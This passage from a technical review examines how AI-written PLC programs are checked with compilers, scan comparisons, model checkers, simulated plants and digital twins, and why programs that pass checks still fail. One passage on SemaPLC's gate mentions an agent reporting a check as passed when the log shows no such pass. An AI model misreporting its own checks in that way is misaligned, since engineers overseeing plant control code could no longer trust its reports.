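Hard test conditions can also reject correct code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports on generated tests for 257 programming problems. On 120 of the problems, the extra tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed, but on 134 they rejected some programs already verified as correct. Some of the tests that rejected verified programs had found real faults, while others were too slow or broke the rules of the problem. At the port, a generated test might require three cranes for a ship that only two can reach and count `WAIT` as a failure. Running each new test first on a function that engineers already trust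 would reveal many such mistakes.

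## How often does PLC code pass its checks and then fail in a simulated plant?

In one large test, AI-written PLC programs that had passed a check failed their task or broke a safety rule in roughly four out of ten runs. Kim and colleagues ran the programs in PLCWorld, their set of simulated plants. The failure rate was 37% for GPT-5.5 programs that had passed a basic format check and 40% for programs that an industrial compiler had accepted. The rate varies widely with task difficulty and with what the check examined.

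### What each check can establish

Compiling a program shows only that it is valid Structured Text with matching types. The compiler has no information about the task, so it accepts both the gripper program that only waits for a fixed time and the one that also checks whether the gripper is holding a part.

Compilers can also reject sound code, because PLC makers extend the standard language in different ways. The open-source compiler MATIEC rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs that Kim and colleagues wrote for their plants, all because of how the programs converted or mixed number types. It accepted all 31 after small rewrites.

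A scan-by-scan comparison runs the candidate on the same inputs as a trusted reference program and compares their outputs after each scan. A recording of the reference works just as well. *Trace2ST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing PLC programs from such recordings, defines scan agreement as the fraction of scans in which every output matches the recording. It also uses probe traces, inputs designed to trigger behavior that a program rarely reaches. The comparison needs a reference, which an operator usually has for a revision of working code but not for a new function.

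Model checking tests a program against stated properties, such as "whenever `LiftUp` is on, `PartHeld` is on". The checker treats the program as a set of states, one for each combination of values its variables can take. In principle, it follows every possible input at every scan until it has covered all the states the program can reach. It then either proves the property or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. A completed proof covers only the stated properties, and some of these can hold trivially, as the one above does for a program that never raises the lift.

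The number of states can also become unmanageable. A timer that counts to ten seconds in steps of ten milliseconds has 1,000 values, and two such timers have a million combinations. Some tools can't handle timers at all. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN, on 174 properties of 32 programs with timers. PLCverif, used with the model checker nuXmv, settled none of the properties, mostly because it didn't support the property or couldn't translate the program.

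*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, 2026) describes a newer checker that handled programs with timers 400 to 2,000 times as fast as nuXmv's method for complete proofs. The checker also finished some proofs that nuXmv had failed to finish within two minutes. The test covered only eight programs.

Whether a check catches the fault in the gripper program with the fixed wait depends on what the person running the check supplies. A comparison with the sound version shows a difference if the gripper in the recording was slow, but not if it was fast. A model checker finds the fault if someone has written the property about `PartHeld`, but passes the program if the only property concerns the order of the commands.

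### Four systems that write, check and repair PLC code

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the four, had a model plan each program as a set of states and transitions, then write the code. MATIEC checks the code, and the system returns one error at a time because a single missing semicolon can cause several errors. The model also writes a formal version of its plan for nuXmv to check, although the final code may differ from the plan. An engineer can step in along the way. The success rate, which mainly measured whether the code compiled, rose from 47% to 72%. In an example from a miniature factory, the first version of the code started a move whenever someone pressed the red button. The corrected version also required that the arm wasn't already holding a component.

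*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) moved the model checking from the plan to the code. One agent retrieves documentation, another writes and ranks several plans, and a third turns the best plan into code. After the code compiles, PLCverif translates it for a model checker. If the user hasn't supplied any properties to check, a language model writes them. A debugging agent uses the errors to suggest repairs, and if the repairs keep failing, the system moves on to the next plan. With GPT-4o, the code compiled for all 23 test tasks but met the required properties for only ten.

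*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the differences between PLC makers. It gives the model similar programs from a library and a list of functions that the chosen maker's controllers support. It then compiles the code in the maker's own software and patches the errors, starting with faulty declarations because these cause many of the others. On a set of 914 tasks, over 90% of programs compiled, at an average cost of 13 cents each. When Claude 3.5 worked on its own, 27% of its programs compiled on Siemens software and 58% on CODESYS, another widely used platform. On the 23 Agents4PLC tasks, 78% of AutoPLC's programs passed model checking.

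SemaPLC, from August 2026, adds new code to an existing project and has the strictest gate of the four. The agent reviews its code against a checklist, compiles it with the rest of the project, and runs it while forcing chosen inputs. After any edit, the agent has to repeat every check. If the agent reports a pass that isn't in the log, the gate treats that check as not done. If a check still fails after two repairs, the system reports the task as incomplete.

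Tu and colleagues give an example from a refinery, where a controller needed a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when a transmitter failed. SemaPLC's first version of the code compiled but used the same setpoint for both. When the agent forced the low-flow input, the output was 2500 instead of 500, so the agent corrected the code and ran the checks again.

They also measured what each check added, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 65 tasks. The score in the last column is the average percentage of outputs that matched a hidden reference, counting programs that didn't build or run as zero.

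| Checks in use | Programs that built | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 |
| Checklist | 70.8% | 30.3 |
| Checklist and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 |
| Checklist, compiler and live run | 84.6% | 54.1 |

The live run added over ten points, seemingly largely because more programs ran at all. Failures to build or run fell from 19.7% of the output checks to 3.3%, but wrong values rose from 16.6% to 24.4%, as many of the newly running programs still behaved wrongly.

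### Code that compiles and behaves wrongly

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. Their benchmark, CycleBench, was published in October 2026 and has 301 tasks. Each task has a written requirement and a reference program hidden from the model. Two PLC engineers reviewed the requirements against the reference programs. The test runs the model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan, for 61,424 scans in all. A single mismatch fails the program.

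Eight models attempted each task directly and with adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, which makes 9,632 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No program that compiled | 1,542 | 16.0% |
| Compiled, then failed | 1,148 | 11.9% |
| Matched the reference on every scan | 6,942 | 72.1% |

If compiling were the only check, 8,090 programs would pass, and 14% of them would be faulty. The faulty share rises sharply with the length of the reference code. Among programs the models wrote directly, about 4% of those that compiled were faulty when the reference had 20 lines or fewer, compared with a third when it had more than 80.

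Repairing compiler errors doesn't necessarily produce more correct programs. With the LLM4PLC version, 90.5% of programs compiled, compared with 84.9% for direct writing, but the share of correct programs was almost the same, at 74.4% and 74.6% respectively. These results are weak evidence about the value of model checking, because Chen and colleagues left it out of their versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC.

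One of the faults they found is in a program by GPT-4o for a shift register, a row of bits that each move one place along when a signal arrives. The new bit `D0` goes into `Q0`, and the old `Q0` goes into `Q1`, and so on:

```
(* correct *)   Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;
(* faulty  *)   Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

The two lines contain the same four assignments in opposite orders. A PLC runs them in order, so the faulty version overwrites `Q0` before copying it, and the new bit fills the whole row. If the row is 1111 and the new bit is 0, the result should be 0111 but is 0000. The outputs stay wrong for two scans, until a reset makes the two programs' outputs match again.

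A test that looks at the outputs only at the end would miss this fault. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison for 157 programs with wrong outputs, checking fewer of the scans each time:

| Scans compared | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 (7%) |
| Every fifth scan | 34 (22%) |
| Only the last scan | 98 (62%) |

The first two rows also include the first and last scans of each test. Some of these brief errors might do no harm on a machine that responds slowly. But comparing every scan adds almost no work once the program is running, so there is little reason to skip any.

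### CycleGen and the quality of a model's own tests

Chen and colleagues also built CycleGen, a method that needs no reference program. The model writes tests from the requirement. Then, in a separate context without the tests, it writes five programs. Each program that doesn't compile gets one repair. The system runs the tests on all the programs and picks the one that does best, even if it fails some tests.

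CycleGen raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, but used more than nine times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from having more programs to choose from. Generating five programs and taking the first that compiled gave 79.9%, and repairing compiler errors raised this to 81.7%. Choosing by test results added the last 1.6 points. This step turned 49 failures into passes, but caused ten tasks to fail that would otherwise have passed.

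The tests were too unreliable to serve as a pass criterion. In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of these tests on the reference programs, which are correct by definition. The reference program passed every test in only 75 sets, so a gate that required a perfect score would have rejected a correct program 46% of the time. When they planted small faults in the reference programs, the sets that the original programs had passed still missed 27% of the faulty versions.

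SemaPLC's gate did much better at keeping faulty code out. Chen and colleagues ran it on all 301 tasks with GPT-4o and compared its decisions with their own scoring. The final program was correct on 138 tasks and wrong or missing on the other 163:

| Gate's decision | Correct | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69 | 6 |
| Not accepted | 69 | 157 |

The gate admitted about 4% of the bad results, and 8% of the programs it admitted were faulty. It also failed to accept half of the correct programs. Of those, it explicitly rejected 42, and the other 27 had no complete and current result. Missing these programs may be acceptable to an operator who can keep using the old function. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the experiment used an adapted version of SemaPLC with limits on time and cost, so the balance between admitting faulty programs and missing correct ones could be different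 elsewhere.

### How PLCWorld works

CycleBench fixes its inputs in advance, whereas PLCWorld, also from October 2026, is a closed-loop simulation. One scan works like this:

(*C*ₜ₊₁, *Y*ₜ) = Exec(*C*ₜ, *X*ₜ; Δ*t*)

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ₜ, *Y*ₜ, θₜ, Δ*t*)

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *H*(*P*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Exec runs the program once, using the inputs *X* and the memory *C* that the program keeps between scans, and produces the outputs *Y*. *F* then advances the plant's state *P* by one scan, which lasts Δ*t*, and *H* computes the resulting sensor readings. θ is the set of conditions for the run, such as the gripper's speed.

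In one of PLCWorld's easy tasks, a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and a scan lasts 0.01 seconds. Suppose a program controls a gripper like this one and a lift. It closes the gripper, waits 0.15 seconds and raises the lift:

| Scan | Commands | Gripper that needs 0.12 s | Gripper that needs 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close | Starts closing | Starts closing |
| 12 | Close | Holds the workpiece | Is still closing |
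| 15 | Close, raise lift | Rises with the workpiece | Rises without it |
| 20 | Close, raise lift | Is still holding it | Is closed and empty |

A correct program has to work with both grippers. This one gives the same commands at the same times in both runs, and the fault is visible only in the simulated workpiece.

PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half about moving equipment into position and half about handling materials. An easy task involves one basic function, such as picking up a product. A medium task combines several functions of one job. A hard task has independent jobs that share equipment, such as assembly, inspection and rework around one rotating table. Kim and colleagues run each program under several conditions, with different starting positions, response times or requests, for a total of 473 pairs of a task and a condition. They give the model the permitted ranges but not the exact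 values.

Each run is judged separately on task success and safety, so a run can succeed and still include a violation. It succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with the required events in the right order. A completion signal from the program isn't enough. The run counts as a safety violation if the program breaks any safety rule, for example by moving equipment without the required interlock, even if the plant recovers.

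Execution Gap combines the two judgments for programs that have already passed some earlier check:

Execution Gap = accepted runs with a task failure, a safety violation or both / all accepted runs

For the main results, the earlier check confirms that the program parses, has the right structure and uses its inputs and outputs correctly, but it does not fully compile the program. The measure also counts runs rather than programs. A program that works under four conditions and fails under a fifth adds one failed run in five, but an operator would have to treat the whole program as faulty.

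### How far to trust its judgments

Kim and colleagues tested the evaluator on alternative programs and programs with planted faults. They also wrote a reference program for every task. After some changes to number types, all the reference programs succeeded without a violation under all 473 conditions, which shows that every task is possible. Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed the task descriptions, and the team revised 18 of these.

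Testing a program under several conditions helps catch faults that a single condition would miss. In 16 of the 739 runs of the 542 programs with planted faults, the fault made no difference and the evaluator accepted the run. A trial that used only the condition from one of those 16 runs would have admitted the faulty program.

Kim and colleagues also ran over a thousand AI-written programs on a second system that executes Structured Text. Its judgments matched those from the first system in all 5,570 runs. Both systems used the same simulated plants, which the researchers have not compared with measurements from real equipment.

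### The scores

Each model wrote three programs per task, each in a single attempt with no tools and no feedback. Three programs under 473 conditions make 1,419 runs per model:

| Model | Task success | Accepted runs | Bad runs among those accepted | Execution Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.65% | 1,393 | 520 | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.17% | 1,170 | 359 | 30.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.42% | 1,028 | 341 | 33.17% |
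| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.19% | 1,299 | 643 | 49.50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.27% | 924 | 433 | 46.86% |
| GPT-4o | 2.18% | 219 | 192 | 87.67% |

A smaller Execution Gap doesn't always mean a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5 partly because more of its programs failed the format check, which excluded them from the calculation.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84% of runs on both easy and medium tasks, but in only 24.5% of runs on hard ones. The other models also did much worse on hard tasks. Hard tasks tend to have shared equipment and many more inputs and outputs, so the scores don't show which of these lowers the success rate.

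Of GPT-5.5's 520 bad runs, 289 failed the task without breaking a safety rule, 215 failed the task and broke a rule, and 16 completed the task but broke a rule. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 of the 758 runs that completed the task broke a safety rule. A test that checked only for task completion would have passed those 16 GPT-5.5 runs and 71 Gemini runs.

The most common problem, seen in 73% of the failed runs across all models and methods, was that the plant never properly finished the job. Few of these programs were merely slow. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for the whole task, fewer than 2% of these runs succeeded. Most were probably stuck or had already made a mistake they couldn't undo, though some also missed earlier deadlines that weren't extended.

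These scores will date quickly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 2% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 63% with the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, were available by December 2026, but PLCWorld's published scores don't include them. I expect them to do considerably better, especially if they can test their code in a simulator before submitting it.

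### Whether checking and repair helped

Kim and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the four systems described above, all using GPT-5.5, with one program per task:

| Method | Task success | Execution Gap | Typical tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.10% | 39.22% | 12,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 44.35% | 48,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 48.84% | 73,000 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 40.69% | 31,000 |
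| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 45.53% | 524,000 |

The token figures are medians from separate runs on 18 of the tasks. None of the four systems consistently improved the results. AutoPLC had the highest success rate, but its lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.5 alone could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points worse to 10.4 points better.

Many of the checks never finished, so this is weaker evidence against checking than it may appear. LLM4PLC's model checker ran out of time on 63 of the 100 tasks, hit a tool error on 23 more, and approved only one plan. Agents4PLC's model checker ran out of time on 69. The systems also made few revisions. In the 18-task sample, LLM4PLC revised its first program on only five tasks and AutoPLC on only two.

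AutoPLC's programs compiled in CODESYS for 94 tasks, but 179 of their 452 simulated runs (40%) ended in a task failure, a safety violation or both. SemaPLC's programs passed its own checks on 89 tasks and failed in 172 of 414 simulated runs (42%). Those checks include running the code, but the agent sets the inputs by hand, so they can miss a wrong assumption about how the plant responds.

Agents4PLC's results look much more encouraging at first. When the model checker proved all the generated properties, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 runs, with no safety violations. The results for its other programs make that harder to interpret:

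| Result of model checking | Tasks | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 (92.5%) |
| A property held for an empty reason | 6 | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
| Out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 (41.8%) |

Programs that violated a property did just as well as those that passed, and both groups did much better than programs on which the checker ran out of time. A checker is more likely to finish on a small program for a simple task, and models also tend to get simple tasks right, so the high success rate of proved programs may have little to do with the proof. To separate the effect of the proof from that of task difficulty, researchers would need to compare proved and unproved programs for the same tasks.

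The second row also suggests that a gate based on these properties would reject a lot of working code. Some of the generated properties may have been stricter than the task required. In other cases, because the checker allows any combination of sensor readings, it may have found a violation that depends on inputs the plant would never produce.

### A program and its properties with the same mistake

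The three failed runs among Agents4PLC's proved programs all came from one program. Its task was to release a workpiece that a gripper was holding onto a receiver. A sensor signal called X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece. The model took it to mean that the receiver was ready for the workpiece, and wrote code that amounts to this:

```
OpenGripper := ReleaseRequested AND X22;
```

The gripper waits for X22 before it opens, but X22 can't turn on until the gripper has opened. In all three simulated runs, the gripper stayed closed for the full 1,600 scans.

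Agents4PLC generates its properties from the task description without using the code, but here the properties contained the same misreading. One of them required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The gate would therefore have passed the faulty program, which satisfies that property, and rejected a correct one, which would violate it.

The model checker couldn't expose the mistake because it had no model of the plant. It allowed X22 to turn on at any time, so the gripper could open normally during the check.

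The lifting program didn't wait for a sensor when it needed to, while this one waits for a sensor when it shouldn't. Requiring a sensor condition for every movement would fix the lifting program but wouldn't catch the fault in this one.

A model checker could find the circular wait if it had a description of the receiver in which X22 turns on only after a release. Someone has to write that description, whether for a model checker or a simulator. If that person misreads the signal in the same way, the simulated X22 will turn on before the workpiece arrives, and the faulty program will still pass.

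## When can a simulated plant stand in for the real one?

A simulated plant can replace the real one in a trial if engineers have measured how closely the two match on whatever the pass criterion depends on, and if the real plant hasn't changed since. Kim and colleagues haven't made that comparison for PLCWorld, so its scores show how programs behave in plausible plants, not in particular real ones. A model can also be good for one purpose and useless for another; for example, a port simulator might predict unloading times to within a few minutes but miss every collision.

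### What a plant model contains

A plant model has variables that describe the plant's state and rules for how they change. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, describe a model of an imaginary chemical plant that makes acetone. It has 113 variables, such as temperatures, pressures and amounts of liquid, and normally advances in steps of six seconds of plant time. One of its rules concerns the condenser, which cools vapor back into liquid:

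rate of pressure change = (*V* − *F*) / *C*

*V* is the rate at which vapor arrives, *F* is the rate at which it condenses, and *C* sets how strongly the difference between them affects the pressure. The condenser's maximum rate depends partly on an effectiveness factor, η. If 100 units of vapor arrive every hour and a clean condenser (η = 1) can condense 125, the pressure stays steady. If dirt reduces η to 0.7, the condenser can condense only 87.5 units an hour and the pressure climbs, possibly until the safety system stops the plant, but a model that still uses η = 1 predicts a steady pressure.

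Every simulation leaves things out. Vyas and Mercangöz changed the chemistry so that the reaction runs in a liquid at about 63°C, whereas real plants normally use a much hotter gas. Their simulator is acceptable for comparing ways to check a model's decisions, but it can't predict how a real acetone plant would behave. *Physical AI* (2026) lists common gaps between simulated and real robots, including motors that reach their limits, small commands that produce no movement, and delays that vary between commands.

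A port model might leave out the time a crane takes to travel along the rail. Those few minutes hardly affect the average wait over a month, but a model that moves cranes instantly between ships can't show two of them meeting on the rail.

### Fixed models and digital twins

A fixed model changes only when somebody edits it, while a digital twin uses live data to keep matching one particular plant. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, under which data must flow automatically in both directions and a model that only receives data is a "digital shadow". Many engineers call both kinds of model digital twins.

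Live data can correct the model's variables without correcting its rules. If the twin of the acetone plant receives a pressure reading every second, each simulation starts from the right pressure. But if the twin still uses η = 1 when the plant's η is 0.7, the prediction soon goes wrong.

### Checking the model against measurements

*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure for computer networks that would also suit a port:

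1. Choose the measurements that matter for the intended use, and a tolerance for each.
2. Run the same test at the same time on the real system and the twin.
3. Decide beforehand which runs to discard, and apply the same rule to both.
4. Collect the data with a single script and log everything.
5. Compare the full range of results, and report whether the twin meets each tolerance.

A port might require the simulated median unloading time to be within 5% of the real one and the 95th percentile to be within 10%. The second requirement matters because a model can match typical days without ever producing very slow ones.

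Equipment wears out, so a model that passes validation this year may fail next year. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) proposes validating the model continuously while the plant runs. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), an updated model also needs a check before anyone uses it for decisions, and one fixed error threshold may not suit all operating conditions. A 20-minute error matters more for a ship that takes two hours to unload than for one that takes 18.

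### Virtual commissioning and real controllers

Commissioning is the work of getting new equipment and its control programs running before production starts. In virtual commissioning, engineers do much of this work on a simulated plant, often before the real equipment exists.

*Simulation-Based Auto-Generated PLC Program Validation for Estabilishing Autonomous Manufacturing* (Nam et al., 2025) describes how the carmakers Hyundai and Kia test automatically generated PLC programs in simulation. Engineers draw the process as a flowchart, and software translates it into ladder diagram, a graphical PLC language. A virtual production line combines other engineers' 3D models of the equipment with the robots' paths. The program then runs on a PLC emulator, which exchanges input and output signals with the virtual line. Engineers can watch the simulated equipment move and look for collisions, design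 conflicts and errors in the program.

Hyundai used this method for the body shop of a new plant. So and colleagues report that programming time and error rates fell significantly, but they give no figures and don't say how many faults appeared later on the real line. Their code comes from a fixed translation of flowcharts, not from a language model. The simulation stage could test AI-written code in the same way, since the emulator runs any program an engineer loads.

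When virtual commissioning takes place before construction, nobody can compare the model with the finished plant. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a virtual version of UK XFEL, a proposed X-ray laser still at the design stage. The researchers could tune its simulated magnets through a virtual control system, but the real magnets may behave differently.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the emulator with a real controller. In *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), a nuclear plant simulator of the kind used for training calculates water levels, flows and valve positions and sends them over an industrial network to a real PLC, which controls the water level in a simulated steam generator. The researchers built this setup for security studies, because real equipment has quirks and weaknesses that a simulated controller may lack.

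*Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that these tests show little of what happens inside the controller, and describes running the controller's unmodified software in an emulator that records internal signals as well as outputs. Neither approach improves the plant model. If crane 4 is missing from the simulated rail, a real PLC will drive crane 3 through the space crane 4 should occupy, and the test will show no collision.

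### Measured differences between simulation and reality

Researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the real machine, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written programs for physical machines. The few measurements for AI-written code mostly concern robots. Comparable figures for PLC programs, process plants or port schedulers are hard to find.

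*RESET* (2026) reports one of the larger comparisons. The researchers froze programs that had been through simulation and ran them unchanged on four kinds of robot:

| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| xTrainer | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1 | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

The G1 is a humanoid whose base shifts whenever its arms move, and the program didn't correct for the shift.

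For two of the robots, the researchers also recreated the layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is more impressive because its outcomes would match only about 66% of the time if they were unrelated. The xTrainer's would match about 89% of the time, because it nearly always succeeds in both settings.

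Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HuGo*, had GPT-5.4 write programs for a G1. They took the three programs with the best simulated results on each of two tasks and ran each program 15 times on the real robot:

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 90% | 93% |
| Press a button | 90% | 20% |
| Press a button | 79% | 73% |
| Lift a box | 78% | 67% |
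| Lift a box | 70% | 20% |
| Lift a box | 64% | 7% |

The first two programs had the same score in simulation, but one of them nearly always failed in reality. Its hand stopped a few centimeters short of the button, which didn't happen in the simulator. More simulated runs wouldn't have revealed this, because the error was in the simulation model and affected every run. GPT-5.4 then revised the program using records of the real attempts, and the program's success rate rose in three steps from 20% to 90%. A port can't collect failures this way on a real quay, because they could do harm that a robot missing a button does not.

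In *Agentic RSR* (2026), ten of 18 robot tasks passed in simulation, and eight of those ten also succeeded on the real robot. With so few tasks, the true rate at which tasks that pass in simulation also succeed on the real robot could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Testers can prepare for such errors by making the simulator wrong on purpose. *ControlHarbor* (2026) tests controllers written by AI agents on simulated plants with altered properties, delayed and noisy sensors, and outside disturbances. A simulated hand that sometimes stopped three centimeters short would probably have exposed the bad button program. The tester would still have to choose a realistic size for the error.

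### Testing recovery actions in a twin

Vyas and colleagues use a simulated plant as a gate during an emergency. Their framework, published in June 2026, tests actions and setpoints (the target values that ordinary controllers try to maintain). It doesn't write or test functions for a library. Six software agents share the work, and language models are mainly needed for planning and action:

1. The monitoring agent detects a fault by comparing sensor readings with normal operation.
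2. The planning agent retrieves a map of the plant's permitted states from a database and chooses a route from the faulty state to a working one.
3. The action agent turns the route into commands or setpoints, such as opening a valve to 30%.
4. The simulation agent runs these in the twin, starting from the plant's current state with the fault included.
5. The validation agent approves the proposal or returns a list of the checks it failed.
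6. The reprompting agent uses that list to ask for a better plan or action.

The validation agent relies mainly on fixed rules. The simulated plant must reach the target state within a set time, without breaking an interlock or leaving its operating limits. Temperatures and levels must not overshoot too far or take too long to settle, and no valve or pump may need to move faster or farther than it can. If the agents find no acceptable proposal in time, a separate safety system takes over.

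Vyas and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated plants. The first, modeled on a laboratory unit, fills three tanks with liquid and empties them into a fourth. The second is a stirred-tank reactor with a cooling jacket, where the agents adjust the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. Each model had ten runs per fault:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
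| Mixing: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: loss of heat transfer | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The mixing results add up to 50 of 50 for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 of 50 for GPT-4o-mini. Vyas and colleagues report totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which probably each include ten runs without a fault. For the reactor, the totals are 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini and 23 of 30 for GPT-4o-mini.

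GPT-4.1-mini never needed a second attempt on the mixing plant. With the stuck cooling valve, it typically needed about two retries, and all ten runs succeeded. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on its first attempt in four of ten runs with the same fault, but the other six failed despite a limit of five retries. Feedback helps a model correct a slip, but not a misunderstanding of the fault.

A mixing run took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 with GPT-4o-mini. Reactor runs took 52 and 43 seconds, respectively. Each call to a language model took two or three seconds, and the rest of the time went to retrieving data, simulating, checking and retrying.

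The simulated plant had no unexpected differences from the twin, so these results measure how well the agents satisfy the checks but don't test whether those checks would protect a real plant. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would have to allow for errors in the twin.

Much of this design would also suit a gate for library code, including the written criteria, specific feedback, retry limit and deadline. Library code would need more testing, however, because one simulation from the current state can be enough for a single action but not for a function that the system will call again.

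### Earlier and later versions

*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) describes the first version, which controlled a small heater and used a validator without a separate digital twin. Checking and retrying raised GPT-3.5's share of correct decisions from 60% to 85%, but GPT-4o was already correct more than 99% of the time.

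The handover to a safety system is easy to get wrong. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system that takes over when retries run out. But in the paper's experimental procedure, the program instead sends the latest rejected action to the plant and labels this step a fallback. This did no harm because the plant was simulated. On real equipment, the check would only delay a rejected action, not block it. The June 2026 reactor study instead uses a fixed fallback policy and counts every run that needs it as a failure.

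*OperAItor*, from November 2026, compares several ways of checking actions on the acetone plant. Without any agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents and some form of checking, three of the four language models reduced this to between five and eight. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no checking. Fixed rules reduced this to seven, but using another language model as the judge raised it to 15.

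Vyas and Mercangöz also found four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, in which none of the single actions they tried could save the plant. In such cases, a gate that rejects every action is working correctly. Again, the twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the twin is wrong.

### When the emergency makes the model wrong

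An emergency may require new code because the plant has changed in a way no one expected, and the same change can make the simulator wrong. Vyas and colleagues note that a digital twin can test actions only against faults that someone has already modeled.

Suppose the port's simulator has a setting for cranes that are out of service. Engineers wrote it for planned maintenance, when a crane first drives to a parking place beyond the working quay, so the setting takes the crane off the simulated rail. Then crane 4's drive burns out in the middle of the quay, and the system applies the same setting. When the big ship arrives at the right end, the two revisions of `assign_cranes` do this:

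| Revision | On the simulated quay | On the real quay |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Sends cranes 5, 6 and 3, and the ship finishes in 12 hours | Crane 3 hits crane 4, or an interlock stops it and the ship takes 18 hours |
| Correct | Returns `WAIT` for 30 minutes until the requirement drops to two cranes, and the ship finishes after 18.5 hours | The same |

The faulty revision wins by 6.5 hours in simulation. If the program that checks the hard constraints takes its crane positions from the simulated rail, it finds nothing between crane 3 and the ship, so it accepts the faulty revision. It also rejects the correct one for returning `WAIT` when three cranes seem to be available. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) warns that several checks can share one biased simulation and all accept the same wrong evidence.

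Comparing the simulator with past measurements wouldn't reveal the error. The setting works as intended on ordinary days, and after the breakdown no real crane can pass crane 4, so the records contain no attempt to compare with the simulation. Live data might not reveal the error either, because the burnt-out drive could also have cut the power to crane 4's position sensor, and the twin might take the missing reading to mean that the crane isn't there.

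The port can test the simulator before testing any new function. An engineer orders simulated crane 3 to drive past crane 4, which takes seconds. If the simulator shows no collision, it isn't fit for this trial. Someone on the quay should also confirm where crane 4 is, whether it can move and whether the rail is damaged. If any of this is uncertain, the port can run the trial on several versions of the quay, with crane 4 at different positions and with the rail open or blocked, and accept only functions that pass on all of them. This will reject some sound functions, but a longer wait does much less harm than a collision.

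A process plant is harder to inspect because many faults are inside pipes and vessels. Gill and colleagues point out that the same symptom can have several causes, each needing a different response. Rising pressure in the acetone plant could mean a dirty condenser or a cooling valve that has stuck partly closed. If the condenser is dirty, opening the valve further may help, but if the valve is stuck, the command does nothing. A twin that simulates the wrong cause can therefore reject the right action or approve the wrong one.

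### How long the plant can wait

A trial is useful only if it finishes before the plant reaches a dangerous state, with enough time left to shut down or hand over control. If the model makes *k* attempts, each taking *g* seconds to write and *s* seconds to simulate, the limit is roughly:

*k* × (*g* + *s*) ≤ *T* − *h*

*T* is the time until the plant reaches a limit, and *h* is the time a safe handover takes, so *T* − *h* is the time available for writing and testing code. Suppose a reactor will overheat in ten minutes and needs two minutes to shut down, which leaves 480 seconds. If writing an action takes 5 seconds and simulating it takes 45, there is time for nine attempts. Testing a new function that needs 200 such simulations would take two and a half hours on one computer. On 100 computers, each test would take 90 seconds, leaving time for five attempts.

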